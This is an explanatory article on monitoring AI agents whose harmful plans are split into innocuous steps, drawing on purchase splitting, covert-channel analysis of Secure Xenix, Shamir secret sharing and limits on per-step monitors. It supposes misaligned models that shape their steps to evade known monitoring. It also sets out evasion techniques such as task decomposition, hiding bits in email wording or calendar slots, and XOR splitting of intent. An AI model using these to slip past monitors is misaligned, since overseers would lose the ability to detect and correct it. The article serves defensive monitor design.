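# Monitoring AI agents whose harmful plans are spread across innocuous-looking steps

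## What a monitor sees when harm is spread over many steps

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Companies therefore often check an agent's actions with a monitor, a separate system (in many cases another AI model) that reads what the agent does and flags whatever looks harmful. The simplest monitors look at one action at a time. They can catch an action that is harmful by itself, like wiping a customer database, but they have trouble when many ordinary actions add up to harm. Auditors, bank regulators and designers of secure computers worked on versions of this problem decades ago.

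### Twelve payments of 900 dollars

Suppose a company lets an office agent pay invoices of up to 1,000 dollars on its own but requires a manager to approve larger ones. The agent makes twelve payments of 900 dollars to one supplier. Each payment is within the limit, but a single invoice for the total of 10,800 dollars would have needed approval.

Each payment here is a *step*, a single action by an agent and the smallest unit a monitor can judge. An agent's *trajectory* is the full ordered record of its steps and their results on one task. The record grows as the agent works, because an agent is essentially a language model running in a loop. In each round, the model reads the record so far and writes some text or calls a tool, and any tool output is added to the record.

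A *per-step monitor* judges each step without using the earlier ones. It approves all twelve 900-dollar payments because each is below the 1,000-dollar limit. Under a lower limit, the same 10,800 dollars could still be sent in more payments. It would take 22 payments with a 500-dollar limit and 108 with a 100-dollar limit, and by then a manager would have to approve routine purchases such as printer paper. The rule guarantees that no single payment exceeds 1,000 dollars, so *n* payments cannot exceed *n* × 1,000 dollars, but it does not limit *n*.

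A *trajectory-level monitor* can base each verdict on all the steps so far. A simple one could add up the payments to each supplier and require approval once the total passes 1,000 dollars. It would stop the second payment, which brings the total to 1,800. A more ambitious one might read the orders and emails behind the invoices and check whether all twelve belong to a single purchase.

A daily spending cap also requires memory, but only of one number, and it doesn't require judging whether a payment is honest. With a cap of 2,000 dollars a day, the agent can pay two invoices on Monday before the cap blocks the third, and it can pay two more on Tuesday. After six days all twelve payments have gone through, so the daily cap has slowed the loss and given someone time to notice it. Limiting the total takes a cap over a longer period, such as a monthly cap of 5,000 dollars, which would let five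 payments through and block the sixth.

Human employees learned long ago to get around per-transaction limits by splitting purchases. Nextgov's *Old tricks for abusing purchase cards apparently still in use, audit finds* (2011) describes an audit of the US Internal Revenue Service, where selected staff could buy supplies by card for up to 3,000 dollars per transaction. Some managers appeared to be splitting larger orders. For example, a 5,000-dollar purchase of office equipment could go through as two invoices of 2,500 dollars. The auditors found 843 potential split purchases, which checking each transaction against the limit would have missed.

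Firms that sell payment tools for AI agents now combine both kinds of limit. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, requires anyone who sets a custom global limit on an agent's wallet to set four caps together: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. Fireblocks, which also provides wallets for digital assets, pairs a cap on each payment with an hourly or daily ceiling, which limits total spending in that period however many payments the agent attempts. Fireblocks enforces both caps itself rather than leaving them to the agent's code. However, a cap covers only payments that go through the system enforcing it. Circle warns that anyone to whom a wallet has already granted a spending allowance can use it outside Circle without these checks.

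### Detection and false alarms

Adding up payments does not show whether a purchase was split, because twelve payments of 900 dollars may be for twelve separate small orders. The US Army's purchase-card rule, *Split Purchases*, defines a split as intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within a limit. Suppose a cardholder places a 6,000-dollar order on Monday, receives a new request on Wednesday and orders another 5,000 dollars' worth from the same vendor. Under the Army's rule this is not a split, because the cardholder did not know of the second request when placing the first order. The payments would look the same if the cardholder had planned both orders from the start. A monitor that sees only amounts cannot tell these cases apart, though one that also reads the requests and their dates might.

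Two numbers describe how well a monitor detects harm spread over many steps. Its *detection rate* is the fraction of harmful cases that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the fraction of harmless cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) have each monitor give a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and count a flag when the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. They therefore report the detection rate while the false positive rate stays below 10 percent, reasoning that an operator can stop or review only a small part of the harmless work.

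A 10 percent false positive rate is still high when misuse is rare. If 10 tasks in 10,000 are harmful, a monitor with that rate and a 90 percent detection rate flags 9 harmful tasks and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Error rates also depend on whether a "case" is a step or a whole task. If a per-step monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of harmless fifty-step tasks. Published error rates for per-step and whole-task monitors are therefore comparable only after conversion to the same unit.

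Neither rate measures when the monitor detects the harm. A monitor that stops the twelfth payment has detected the split, but 9,900 dollars have already left the account. Pramod and colleagues raise the same concern about stolen data, which nobody can take back once it is out.

### Bits and mutual information

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a single step can tell a monitor. The unit is the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as how a fair coin landed. Ten tosses hold ten bits. *Mutual information* measures how much, on average, observing one thing tells an observer about another:

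I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits before anyone observes Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y a witness's report of it. If the witness is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the witness is guessing, the mutual information is 0. A witness who is right nine times in ten leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

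If someone tosses two fair coins, seeing both gives one bit of information about whether they match, but seeing only one gives 0 bits, because the other coin is equally likely to match it or not. Information about a whole can therefore be completely absent from each of its parts. The cryptographic technique of secret sharing relies on this fact.

If payments of 900 dollars are as common in honest bookkeeping as in dishonest bookkeeping, the mutual information between such a payment and whether the trajectory is harmful is zero. Any monitor that judges each step separately will then flag honest and dishonest payments at the same rate, however intelligent it is. In practice, a single step usually carries some information about harm. Amounts just under a limit are somewhat suspicious in themselves, and a per-step monitor can use that, but it will also flag honest suppliers who happen to charge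 900 dollars.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models as monitors of agents that operate a computer much as a person does. The monitors had more trouble with these agents than with ordinary malicious prompts, probably because individual low-level actions lack the context that would reveal harm. When one agent covertly transferred files, for example, a monitor given only the low-level actions classified the task as benign, but a monitor also given the agent's written reasoning detected the intent.

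### Who is behind the plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI risks partly by which actor has bad intent. In *misuse*, a user instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The model may be obedient and unaware of what its work is for. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *AI control* is oversight meant to limit harm even if the model is working against its operators. For AI control, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might abuse their access. They note that the cases can mix, since a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help it. An outsider can also plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt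 injection.

A monitor's task depends heavily on whether the user or the model has the harmful plan. A user can keep the plan private, split it into subtasks that each look harmless, and give them to the model one at a time. This is called *decomposition*. In Pramod and colleagues' formal definition, the requests together accomplish the harmful aim, but no single request does. The model's reasoning may contain no trace of the aim, because the user never revealed it. A misaligned model does have the aim, and it works inside systems where its operators can in principle record every step, but it may know a good deal about how they monitor it and choose its steps accordingly.

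### Time, accounts and slow leaks

Harm can spread over time within one trajectory, as in the invoice example, and a monitor's memory helps only as far back as it reaches. The US banking regulation in eCFR's *Aggregation* works like a monitor with a one-day memory. Banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. They mustty treat several transactions as one if they know that the same person is behind them and the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, exceeds that total in one business day. A customer can stay below it by depositing 9,900 dollars on each of several days. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains that the bank need not add these deposits together for the report, but that they are still illegal "structuring" if the customer makes them to avoid it. Because the automatic sum covers only one day, detecting structuring over several days depends on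 human suspicion.

Harm can also be spread over several agents or accounts, so that no single trajectory contains enough of it to judge. The definition of structuring cited by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, covers people who act alone or together, at one or more institutions. The Army's *Split Purchases* likewise covers several cardholders under one supervisor who buy similar items within a short time. AI companies face the same difficulty when users open multiple accounts to escape notice, which Casper and colleagues list among the obstacles to monitoring for misuse.

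Even one account can hold many separate conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that reduces each interaction to a single harm score loses the pattern across interactions. In Anthropic's method, a model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user. This lets the monitor use information from many conversations, but a plan spread over ten accounts would still appear in ten separate summaries unless someone links the accounts.

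A slow leak is different again, because even a reader who has every step may find nothing objectionable in any of them. Suppose an agent can open each email with either of two greetings. The choice can carry one bit to a recipient who knows the code, so 256 emails could carry a 256-bit encryption key. This is a simple *covert channel*, a way of passing information that breaks a system's security policy, usually through something not built for communication. A monitor without the code sees only ordinary emails. Limiting the number of emails slows the leak whether or not anyone has spotted the code. At ten emails a day, the key takes 26 days to send, so an operator who replaces it every week makes the leak useless, provided the agent has no faster channel.

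The cases below, from computer security, cryptography and recent AI practice, bear on two questions. What can a monitor guarantee if it judges each step on its own? How much stronger is that guarantee if the monitor also remembers earlier steps, or if the agent is limited in what it can send or do?

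## Secure Xenix: how covert channels were found, measured and handled

### Lampson's confinement problem

Covert channels first drew attention as a problem with hired software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data, as when a payroll program reads a company's salaries. The operating system can stop the service from opening files that the customer has not shared, but it is harder to stop the service from passing on the data it needs for its work. Lampson named this the confinement problem. He noted that a customer who gets bad work can use the wrong results to support a claim for compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

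Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as a service writing the data into a file in its owner's directory. A less obvious leak is the bill, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amount. If a payroll program may charge anything from 100.00 to 109.99 dollars, its choice among the 1,000 possible amounts can carry almost 10 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be much harder.

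Another of his examples needs only permission to read files. Some systems do not let a program open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can send a 1 by opening an agreed file and a 0 by leaving it closed. The service owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files act as clocks, signalling when each side is ready for the next bit. The service only opens and closes files that it is allowed to read, so a per-step monitor that checks permissions would approve every step.

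Lampson sorted such routes into three kinds. Storage channels use something the operating system keeps, such as a file or its lock. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information, and the service hides extra data in them. He reserved the term "covert channel" for things nobody intended to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine, which other programs can detect when they slow down. Later writers count storage channels as covert too. The previous section's emails with two possible greetings would be a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms.

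Complete isolation would solve the problem but is impractical, because a program that may not call any other program cannot even open a file. Lampson instead proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. When the channel is the bill, the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the charge, and the service can accept or refuse the job. Masking also needs *enforcement*, which means that the operating system must make the program's effect on the machine match what the customer specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources. For a customer who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting each channel's *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

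### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense later took up the idea of a tolerable rate in its standard for computers that handle classified data. It published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, in 1983 and adopted a slightly revised version as an official standard in 1985.

By then, designers knew that access rules were not enough to prevent leaks. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving mathematically that the core of an experimental secure operating system obeyed the standard rules on who may read and write what. The proof was correct, but the system's designer then explained that a program with access to secrets could still send signals to a program without it by using up a disk quota, which the second program could detect.

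The Orange Book ranked systems in classes from D, the lowest, to A1. From class B2 up, developers had to search for *storage channels*, in which one program changes something stored and another reads it, directly or indirectly. Class B3 added *timing channels*, in which one program affects how quickly the system responds to another. Class A1 also required formal methods, or mathematical analysis of the design.

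*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, suggests how fast a covert channel may be. It considers a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. A rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, since slowing a channel often slows the computer for honest users too. Wherever possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. Millen stresses that these rates were guidelines, not requirements.

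The National Computer Security Center, which evaluated products against the Orange Book, later published detailed instructions for developers in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993). Many of the guide's examples come from Secure Xenix, a security-hardened version of the UNIX operating system that Gligor had helped design. The guide divides the analysis into three stages, which are finding the channels, measuring them, and deciding what to do about each one.

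### Finding the channels

Gligor describes a covert channel as a variable inside the trusted part of the system, together with the operations that alter it and those that view it. One Secure Xenix channel used a directory with a higher secrecy level than the directory containing it. UNIX refuses to remove a directory that contains files. A program with access to secrets could therefore signal to a program without such access by creating or deleting a file in the secret directory. The second program would try to remove the directory and see whether the attempt failed. The variable is whether the directory is empty, which the first program alters by creating or deleting files and the second views by trying to remove the directory.

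*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Developers therefore cannot find these channels just by looking for bugs, and Gligor recommends a systematic search.

One method is the *shared resource matrix*, which Richard Kemmerer proposed in 1983. The analyst draws a table with a row for each operation and a column for each variable that programs can affect or observe. Each cell records whether the operation reads the variable, modifies it, or both. The analyst then adds indirect reads. For example, a command that shows the length of a printer queue also reads the number of stored jobs if the system computes the length from that number. Any column that contains both a read and a modification is a possible channel.

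The analyst next discards the harmless cases, in which the two programs already have permission to communicate, the sender and receiver are the same program, or the signal carries nothing useful. The analyst then has to look for a realistic way to use each remaining candidate, and some have none. For example, starting a new process in Secure Xenix changes a count in the table of open files, but not in a way that lets the process send a signal through the table. A stricter approach, called noninterference, is to check whether deleting everything one program ever did would change anything another program sees.

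The result is only as complete as the description of the system. For three variables, Gligor compared a matrix built from the Xenix reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An earlier analysis of the Secure Xenix source code by hand took two programmer-years. Automated searches also raise false alarms. On another secure system, SCOMP, a tool reported 68 information flows that it could not prove legal, and only 14 of them produced covert channels.

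### Measuring a channel

After listing the channels, analysts estimate the capacity of each one, which the guide calls its "bandwidth". Gligor recommends a method that Jonathan Millen published in 1989. It assumes the best conditions for the leak: no other programs disturb the channel, and the sender and receiver lose no time coordinating and use the best possible encoding. Other programs can reduce the rate by up to about 75 percent in practice, but a developer cannot rely on them to be running.

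The *inode table*, in which UNIX keeps a record of each file in use, can serve as a covert channel. When the table is full, opening another file fails. The sender can take the last free place by opening a file, or release it by closing the file. The receiver then tries to open a file, and records a 1 if the attempt fails and a 0 if it succeeds. After a success, the receiver closes its file so that the place is free for the next signal.

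The channel is always in one of two states, full or not full, and the time needed to send a bit depends on the current state. If the table is already full and the sender wants to send another 1, it does nothing and the receiver's attempt fails. If the table has a free place, the sender must first fill it, which takes longer. The secret directory also has two states, with "contains a file" in place of "full". The guide's printed edition, headed *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, gives these times for an IBM PS/2 computer:

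| State before the bit | Bit sent | State after the bit | Inode table | Secret directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, or contains a file | 1 | Same | 18 ms | 3,026 ms |
| Full, or contains a file | 0 | Not full, or empty | 18.4 ms | 468 ms |
| Not full, or empty | 0 | Same | 18.2 ms | 446 ms |
| Not full, or empty | 1 | Full, or contains a file | 30 ms | 3,056 ms |

All the times include 6 milliseconds for switching from the sender to the receiver and back. A failed attempt to remove the secret directory took about three seconds, possibly because the developers had deliberately added a delay.

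Millen's method counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Call the two states 0 and 1. Let *a* be the time for a signal that stays in state 0 and *d* the time for one that stays in state 1. Moving from state 0 to state 1 takes *c*, and moving back takes *b*. If N₀(t) and N₁(t) are the numbers of messages of total length *t* that start in each state, then:

N₀(t) = N₀(t − a) + N₁(t − c)

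N₁(t) = N₀(t − b) + N₁(t − d)

The first equation says that a message starting in state 0 begins with one of two signals. One takes time *a* and leaves the channel in state 0, with *t* − *a* remaining for the rest of the message. The other takes time *c* and leaves it in state 1, with *t* − *c* remaining. Over long periods, both counts grow in proportion to *x*ᵗ for some number *x*. Substituting this into the two equations gives:

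(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵈ) = x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾

The largest solution for *x* gives the capacity, C = log₂ x. The logarithm appears because choosing one of 2ⁿ possible messages conveys *n* bits. As a check, if every signal takes the same time T, the formula gives 1/T, or one bit per signal.

For the inode table, the equation becomes (1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴, with time in milliseconds. The solution for x is about 1.0336, which gives 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

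For the secret directory, the guide's solution, x = 1.00051598, gives a capacity of 0.744 bits per second, but the guide prints 0.512 because of an arithmetic error. Its simpler method also shows that 0.512 is too low. That method averages the four times, which is correct if the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often, and gives 0.572 bits per second. Capacity is the maximum rate, so it can't be below 0.572. The sender can exceed 0.572 by using a code with few 1s, since a 1 takes about three seconds and a 0 less than half a second. The error doesn't change how developers should treat the channel, because both 0.512 and 0.744 lie between 0.1 and 1.

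Millen's method counts every possible message, so its result holds for any program that uses the channel, even one much cleverer than the people who analysed the channel. The calculation requires no guess about the program's purpose. The result depends on the measured times, so a faster computer needs new measurements. The method also covers only one channel at a time, and several channels used together can carry more.

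### Closing, slowing or auditing

Gligor sets out three ways to handle a known channel. The first is to eliminate it, often by ending the sharing that makes it possible. If each secrecy level has its own section of memory, a program at one level cannot signal to another by using up the memory. However, some sections may then sit idle while others are full. Developers can also remove the feature that creates the channel. Multics, an older operating system, let users remove directories that contained files, so the secret-directory channel did not exist there. Changing UNIX to allow this could break programs that rely on UNIX refusing to remove such directories.

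If developers cannot practically eliminate a covert channel, they can limit its capacity by adding noise or delay. Many systems number new processes in order, so a program that starts two processes can detect from a gap in the numbers whether another program started one in between. This channel typically carries 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random can make that rate negligible with almost no overhead. Another technique, "fuzzy time", slightly randomizes the clock that programs read, so that they cannot time each other precisely. It slowed one VAX computer by only 5 to 6 percent.

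Delays suit channels that work by using up a resource, because developers can delay only failed requests. Honest programs rarely find the inode table full, so they seldom have to wait. The delay must be longer than a simple average suggests. Suppose a designer wants to reduce the inode table channel to 1 bit per second and adds two seconds to every failed attempt to open a file. If half the bits are 1s, the average bit takes just over a second. But a sender can use mostly fast 0s and few slow 1s, so that each 1 conveys more information, and Millen's formula therefore gives about 2.5 bits per second. Reaching 1 bit per second takes a delay of about 6.3 seconds.

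The third method is to leave the channel open and audit its use, in the hope that the risk of detection will deter people. Gligor summarises the Orange Book's advice as a combination of all three methods. Developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, and slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less where possible. They should audit whatever remains above 0.1 bits per second and can ignore anything slower. Some people doubted that any leak was slow enough to ignore, and Millen mentions a proposed disk server, never built, that would have had no covert channels.

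### Why an audit often cannot tell

An audit trail is a chronological record of what happens on a system, much like an agent's trajectory. Gligor found that an audit often cannot distinguish the use of a covert channel from innocent use of the same operations, even though an auditor, unlike a per-step monitor, can look back over thousands of operations.

The inode table shows why. Opening a file can send a signal, because it takes a place in the table, or receive one, because the attempt fails if the table is full. Programs also open files in ordinary use. A log entry for a successful attempt does not show which of these happened. That depends on the state of the table and the details of the request, which audit logs at the time had no fields to record. Without this information, the auditor may not even be able to tell the sender from the receiver.

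Better logs help, but covert channels remain difficult to audit. Several channels can share the same operation, so an auditor may not know which variable a program was using. Programs can exploit this by spreading their signals over several channels so that each one seems to carry only a constant string of 0s or 1s, which an auditor would take for noise. A sender can also encrypt the data first so that the auditor can't recover what leaked. Auditing is impractical for some low-level timing channels, such as those that rely on processors competing for memory.

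Gligor says a useful audit must be impossible for programs to get around and must not flag ordinary work as a leak. These conditions correspond to a high detection rate and a low false positive rate. They conflict when the suspicious operation is as common as opening a file. Adding a delay, unlike auditing, doesn't require judging whether an operation is ordinary work or a leak.

Auditing still has some value. Gligor considers the secret-directory channel easier to audit than noisier channels and thinks the risk of detection may discourage its use. For many years, nobody said publicly whether malicious users, and not just researchers, had tried to exploit covert channels. According to Millen, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, answered with a one-word "yes" at a workshop.

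### Satellite images and a 64-bit key

Gligor writes that no specific policy justifies the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

One of his examples is a collection of up to 10,000 classified satellite images of farm crops. Each image has 512 by 512 points with 8 bits per point, or about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book calls high, needs about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it can leak at most 18 images, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and the longer it runs, the more likely an audit is to detect it. Gligor therefore calls the threat negligible and would accept this rate or a higher one. His conclusion assumes that no small group of images is especially valuable, since a spy could use the channel to get one particular image in under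 four minutes.

His other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to be ignored under the Orange Book's guideline, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. The key is then exposed for most of its life, and there is little time to detect the leak through auditing. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking a key takes almost nine hours.

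The amount leaked is the rate multiplied by the time, so whether a rate is safe depends on the size of the secret and how long it stays useful. Replacing the key more often helps only if it is replaced well before all of it could leak. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit key replaced every ten minutes could leak 60 bits before it expired, and an attacker could easily guess the other four.

### From leaks to harmful payments

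Information can also flow in a forbidden direction without any secret leaving the system. Gligor gives the example of an accounts-payable program that prints payees' names on signed checks. A trusted employee runs the program, but it includes unverified code. Code hidden there can send a permitted message to a program run by a less trusted user. This message starts a covert channel in the opposite direction, which the user can use to instruct the hidden code and control which checks the company prints.

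Here the covert channel brings instructions in, and the harm is a payment. Printing each check is an ordinary operation for this program, much like the 900-dollar payments in the previous section. The same search for variables and operations can find the channel, because both cases depend on whether one program can influence another across a boundary it should not cross.

Limiting capacity does less to prevent this kind of harm. Choosing one of 1,024 payees takes 10 bits, which a channel of 0.1 bits per second can carry in 100 seconds. If the hidden code already contains the payee's name and the amount, it needs only one bit to trigger it. Limiting payments would restrict the damage more directly than limiting the information that triggers them.

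### Applying the method to an AI agent

An operator could build a similar matrix for an AI agent, with a row for each tool and a column for each thing that the agent can change and an outsider can see. Some columns would be obvious, such as the text of outgoing emails, but others would be as easy to overlook as the inode table, such as the times at which the agent visits a public web page. The agent's calendar could also be a channel if outsiders can see which half-hour slots are free. An eight-hour day has 16 slots and can carry 16 bits, so the agent could leak a 64-bit key in four days.

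An agent's operator can also assume the worst sender, and so does not need to know whether the model, a user or an outsider is behind a leak. The calendar carries at most 16 bits a day in every case, provided the agent can set each slot only once and outsiders see only whether it is free or busy. If the agent can keep changing the slots during the day, the capacity is higher, and the operator has to measure how quickly the agent can change them.

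The search for channels is much harder to transfer to agents, because no complete specification of an agent's behaviour exists. Gligor's analysts did not need to examine the untrusted program, because all its effects passed through a fixed set of operations whose source code they had. An agent's operator rarely has the code behind the websites and services the agent uses, and no code describes how a person will respond to an email. The model is also hard to analyse, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that developers cannot check against a written design, as they could with the Secure Xenix code.

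Text is the largest gap in any such list. An attempt to open a file either succeeds or fails, but an agent can write the same email in a huge number of acceptable ways. If it can choose between two suitable words at 50 places, one email can carry 50 bits, and two can carry a 64-bit key. An operator who cannot list these choices can still count every bit the agent sends, but this limit is very loose. An email of 2,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 16,000 bits, enough for 250 such keys.

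## Shamir's secret sharing: pieces that reveal nothing alone

Secret sharing divides a secret into pieces, called *shares*, so that only a large enough group of them reveals it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, each group of five must be missing the key to a different lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

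Shamir's *threshold scheme* uses arithmetic instead of locks to divide a secret into *n* shares. Any *k* of them are enough to recover the secret, but any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. If an agent's steps worked like shares, a monitor could examine each step separately, make no mistakes, and still learn nothing about the plan.

### A secret on a line

In the simplest useful case, recovering the secret takes two shares, because each share is a point on a straight line and it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the secret is 11. The person sharing it picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line 11 + 5*x*. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, and the shares are its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17.

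| *x* | 11 + 5*x* | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 9 |

Someone with the first two shares can subtract them to find the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from *x* = 1 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The first and third shares differ by 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so they also give a slope of 5 and a secret of 11.

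Someone with only the first share knows that the secret and the slope add up to 16 modulo 17. If the secret is 0, the slope must be 16, and if the secret is 3, the slope must be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all 17 slopes were equally likely, so the share favours no secret over any other. The mutual information between one share and the secret is zero, so more computing power would not help recover the secret.

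The secrecy of a single share depends on working modulo 17. In ordinary arithmetic with slopes from 0 to 16, a first share of 3 would rule out every secret above 3.

For larger values of *k*, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1, whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Any *k* points determine the curve, but if only *k* − 1 points are known, every possible secret still has exactly one curve that passes through them.

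### Two steps and a random bit

Two steps that each show a single bit are enough to hide a plan. Let *m* be 1 if a trajectory is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *r* be a bit set by a fair coin toss. The first step shows *r* and the second shows *r* XOR *m*, where XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Trajectory | First step: *r* | Second step: *r* XOR *m* |
|---|---|---|
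| Harmless (*m* = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless (*m* = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful (*m* = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful (*m* = 1) | 1 | 0 |

The two steps match in a harmless trajectory and differ in a harmful one. As with the two coins in the first section, only a monitor that sees both steps can tell whether the trajectory is harmful.

A monitor that remembers only some of the steps may also fail to detect the plan. To hide a secret bit *m* in *n* steps, an agent can make the first *n* − 1 steps random bits and the last step the XOR of those bits with *m*. Any *n* − 1 of the steps then look like independent coin tosses, and only the full set reveals *m*. *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets* (Bogdanov, Ishai et al., 2016) calls two distributions *k-wise indistinguishable* if they are identical on any *k* symbols. If this holds for harmless and harmful trajectories, a monitor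 that can look at only *k* steps at a time cannot tell them apart.

### A limit on every per-step monitor

Most real steps reveal at least a little. *Total variation distance* measures how much a monitor could get from them. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* give an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

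TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose an agent's payments are spread as follows:

| Payment | Harmless work | Harmful work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 dollars | 60% | 40% |
| 500 to 899 dollars | 30% | 30% |
| 900 to 1,000 dollars | 10% | 30% |

The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. A monitor that flags payments of 900 dollars or more has a detection rate of 30 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. Lowering the threshold to 500 dollars raises the rates to 60 and 40 percent. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, and no rule based only on the amount can widen it.

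To see why, let f(x) be the probability that the monitor flags a step x. Then:

detection rate − false positive rate = Σ f(x) [P_harmful(x) − P_harmless(x)]

The monitor makes this sum as large as possible by always flagging the steps for which the bracket is positive and never flagging the others. The sum is then the total of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance. Therefore:

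detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P_harmful, P_harmless)

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, apply this proof to AI agents. The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor chooses what to flag, so the limit applies to a keyword filter, a panel of experts and an AI model far more capable than the agent. At a distance of zero, no per-step monitor does better than chance, as in the earlier example of 900-dollar payments that are equally common in honest and dishonest bookkeeping. At a distance of 0.01, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1 percent can detect at most 2 percent of harmful steps, compared with 1 percent by chance.

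The limit applies to single verdicts, and an operator can sometimes learn more by combining several. Suppose a per-step monitor flags every 1 in the two-bit example. It flags half of all steps in both harmful and harmless trajectories, so a single verdict doesn't help tell them apart. But a harmful trajectory always contains exactly one flagged step, while a harmless trajectory contains either two or none. An operator who reviews every trajectory with at least one flag will therefore catch all the harmful ones, but will also review half of the harmless ones.

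That trick helps much less when false alarms must be rare. The chance that a task raises any flag is at least the flag rate of its most frequently flagged step and at most the sum of the flag rates of all its steps. If each step has the same distribution in harmful and benign tasks, the detection rate for *n*-step tasks therefore cannot exceed *n* times the false positive rate. With twelve steps and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detection rate is at most 12 percent.

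Monitors that review one trajectory at a time have the same kind of limit when a plan is split across trajectories. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that if everything a monitor sees has the same joint distribution in harmful and harmless work, its detection rate equals its false positive rate, whatever its capacity. Evidence the monitor did not previously see, such as a signed record of who authorised a task, can restore detection. Wu and colleagues also note that clearing a monitor's memory between tasks does not by itself make harmful work indistinguishable from harmless work, because the separate tasks may still contain clues.

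### Monitors that miss what they could see

A monitor can also do much worse than the limit allows. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured this shortfall for nine language models. An assistant told a customer a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and each model had to decide whether the detail came from someone else's record. Xu scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the fraction of harmless cases approved. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the highest possible score is ½ + ½TV.

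When the leaked value was another plausible address, the distance was zero by design, so the models could do no better than chance and scored about 50 percent. When the leaked value was always the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged only 60.9 percent. In a further test, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, but it had no effect when the distance was zero.

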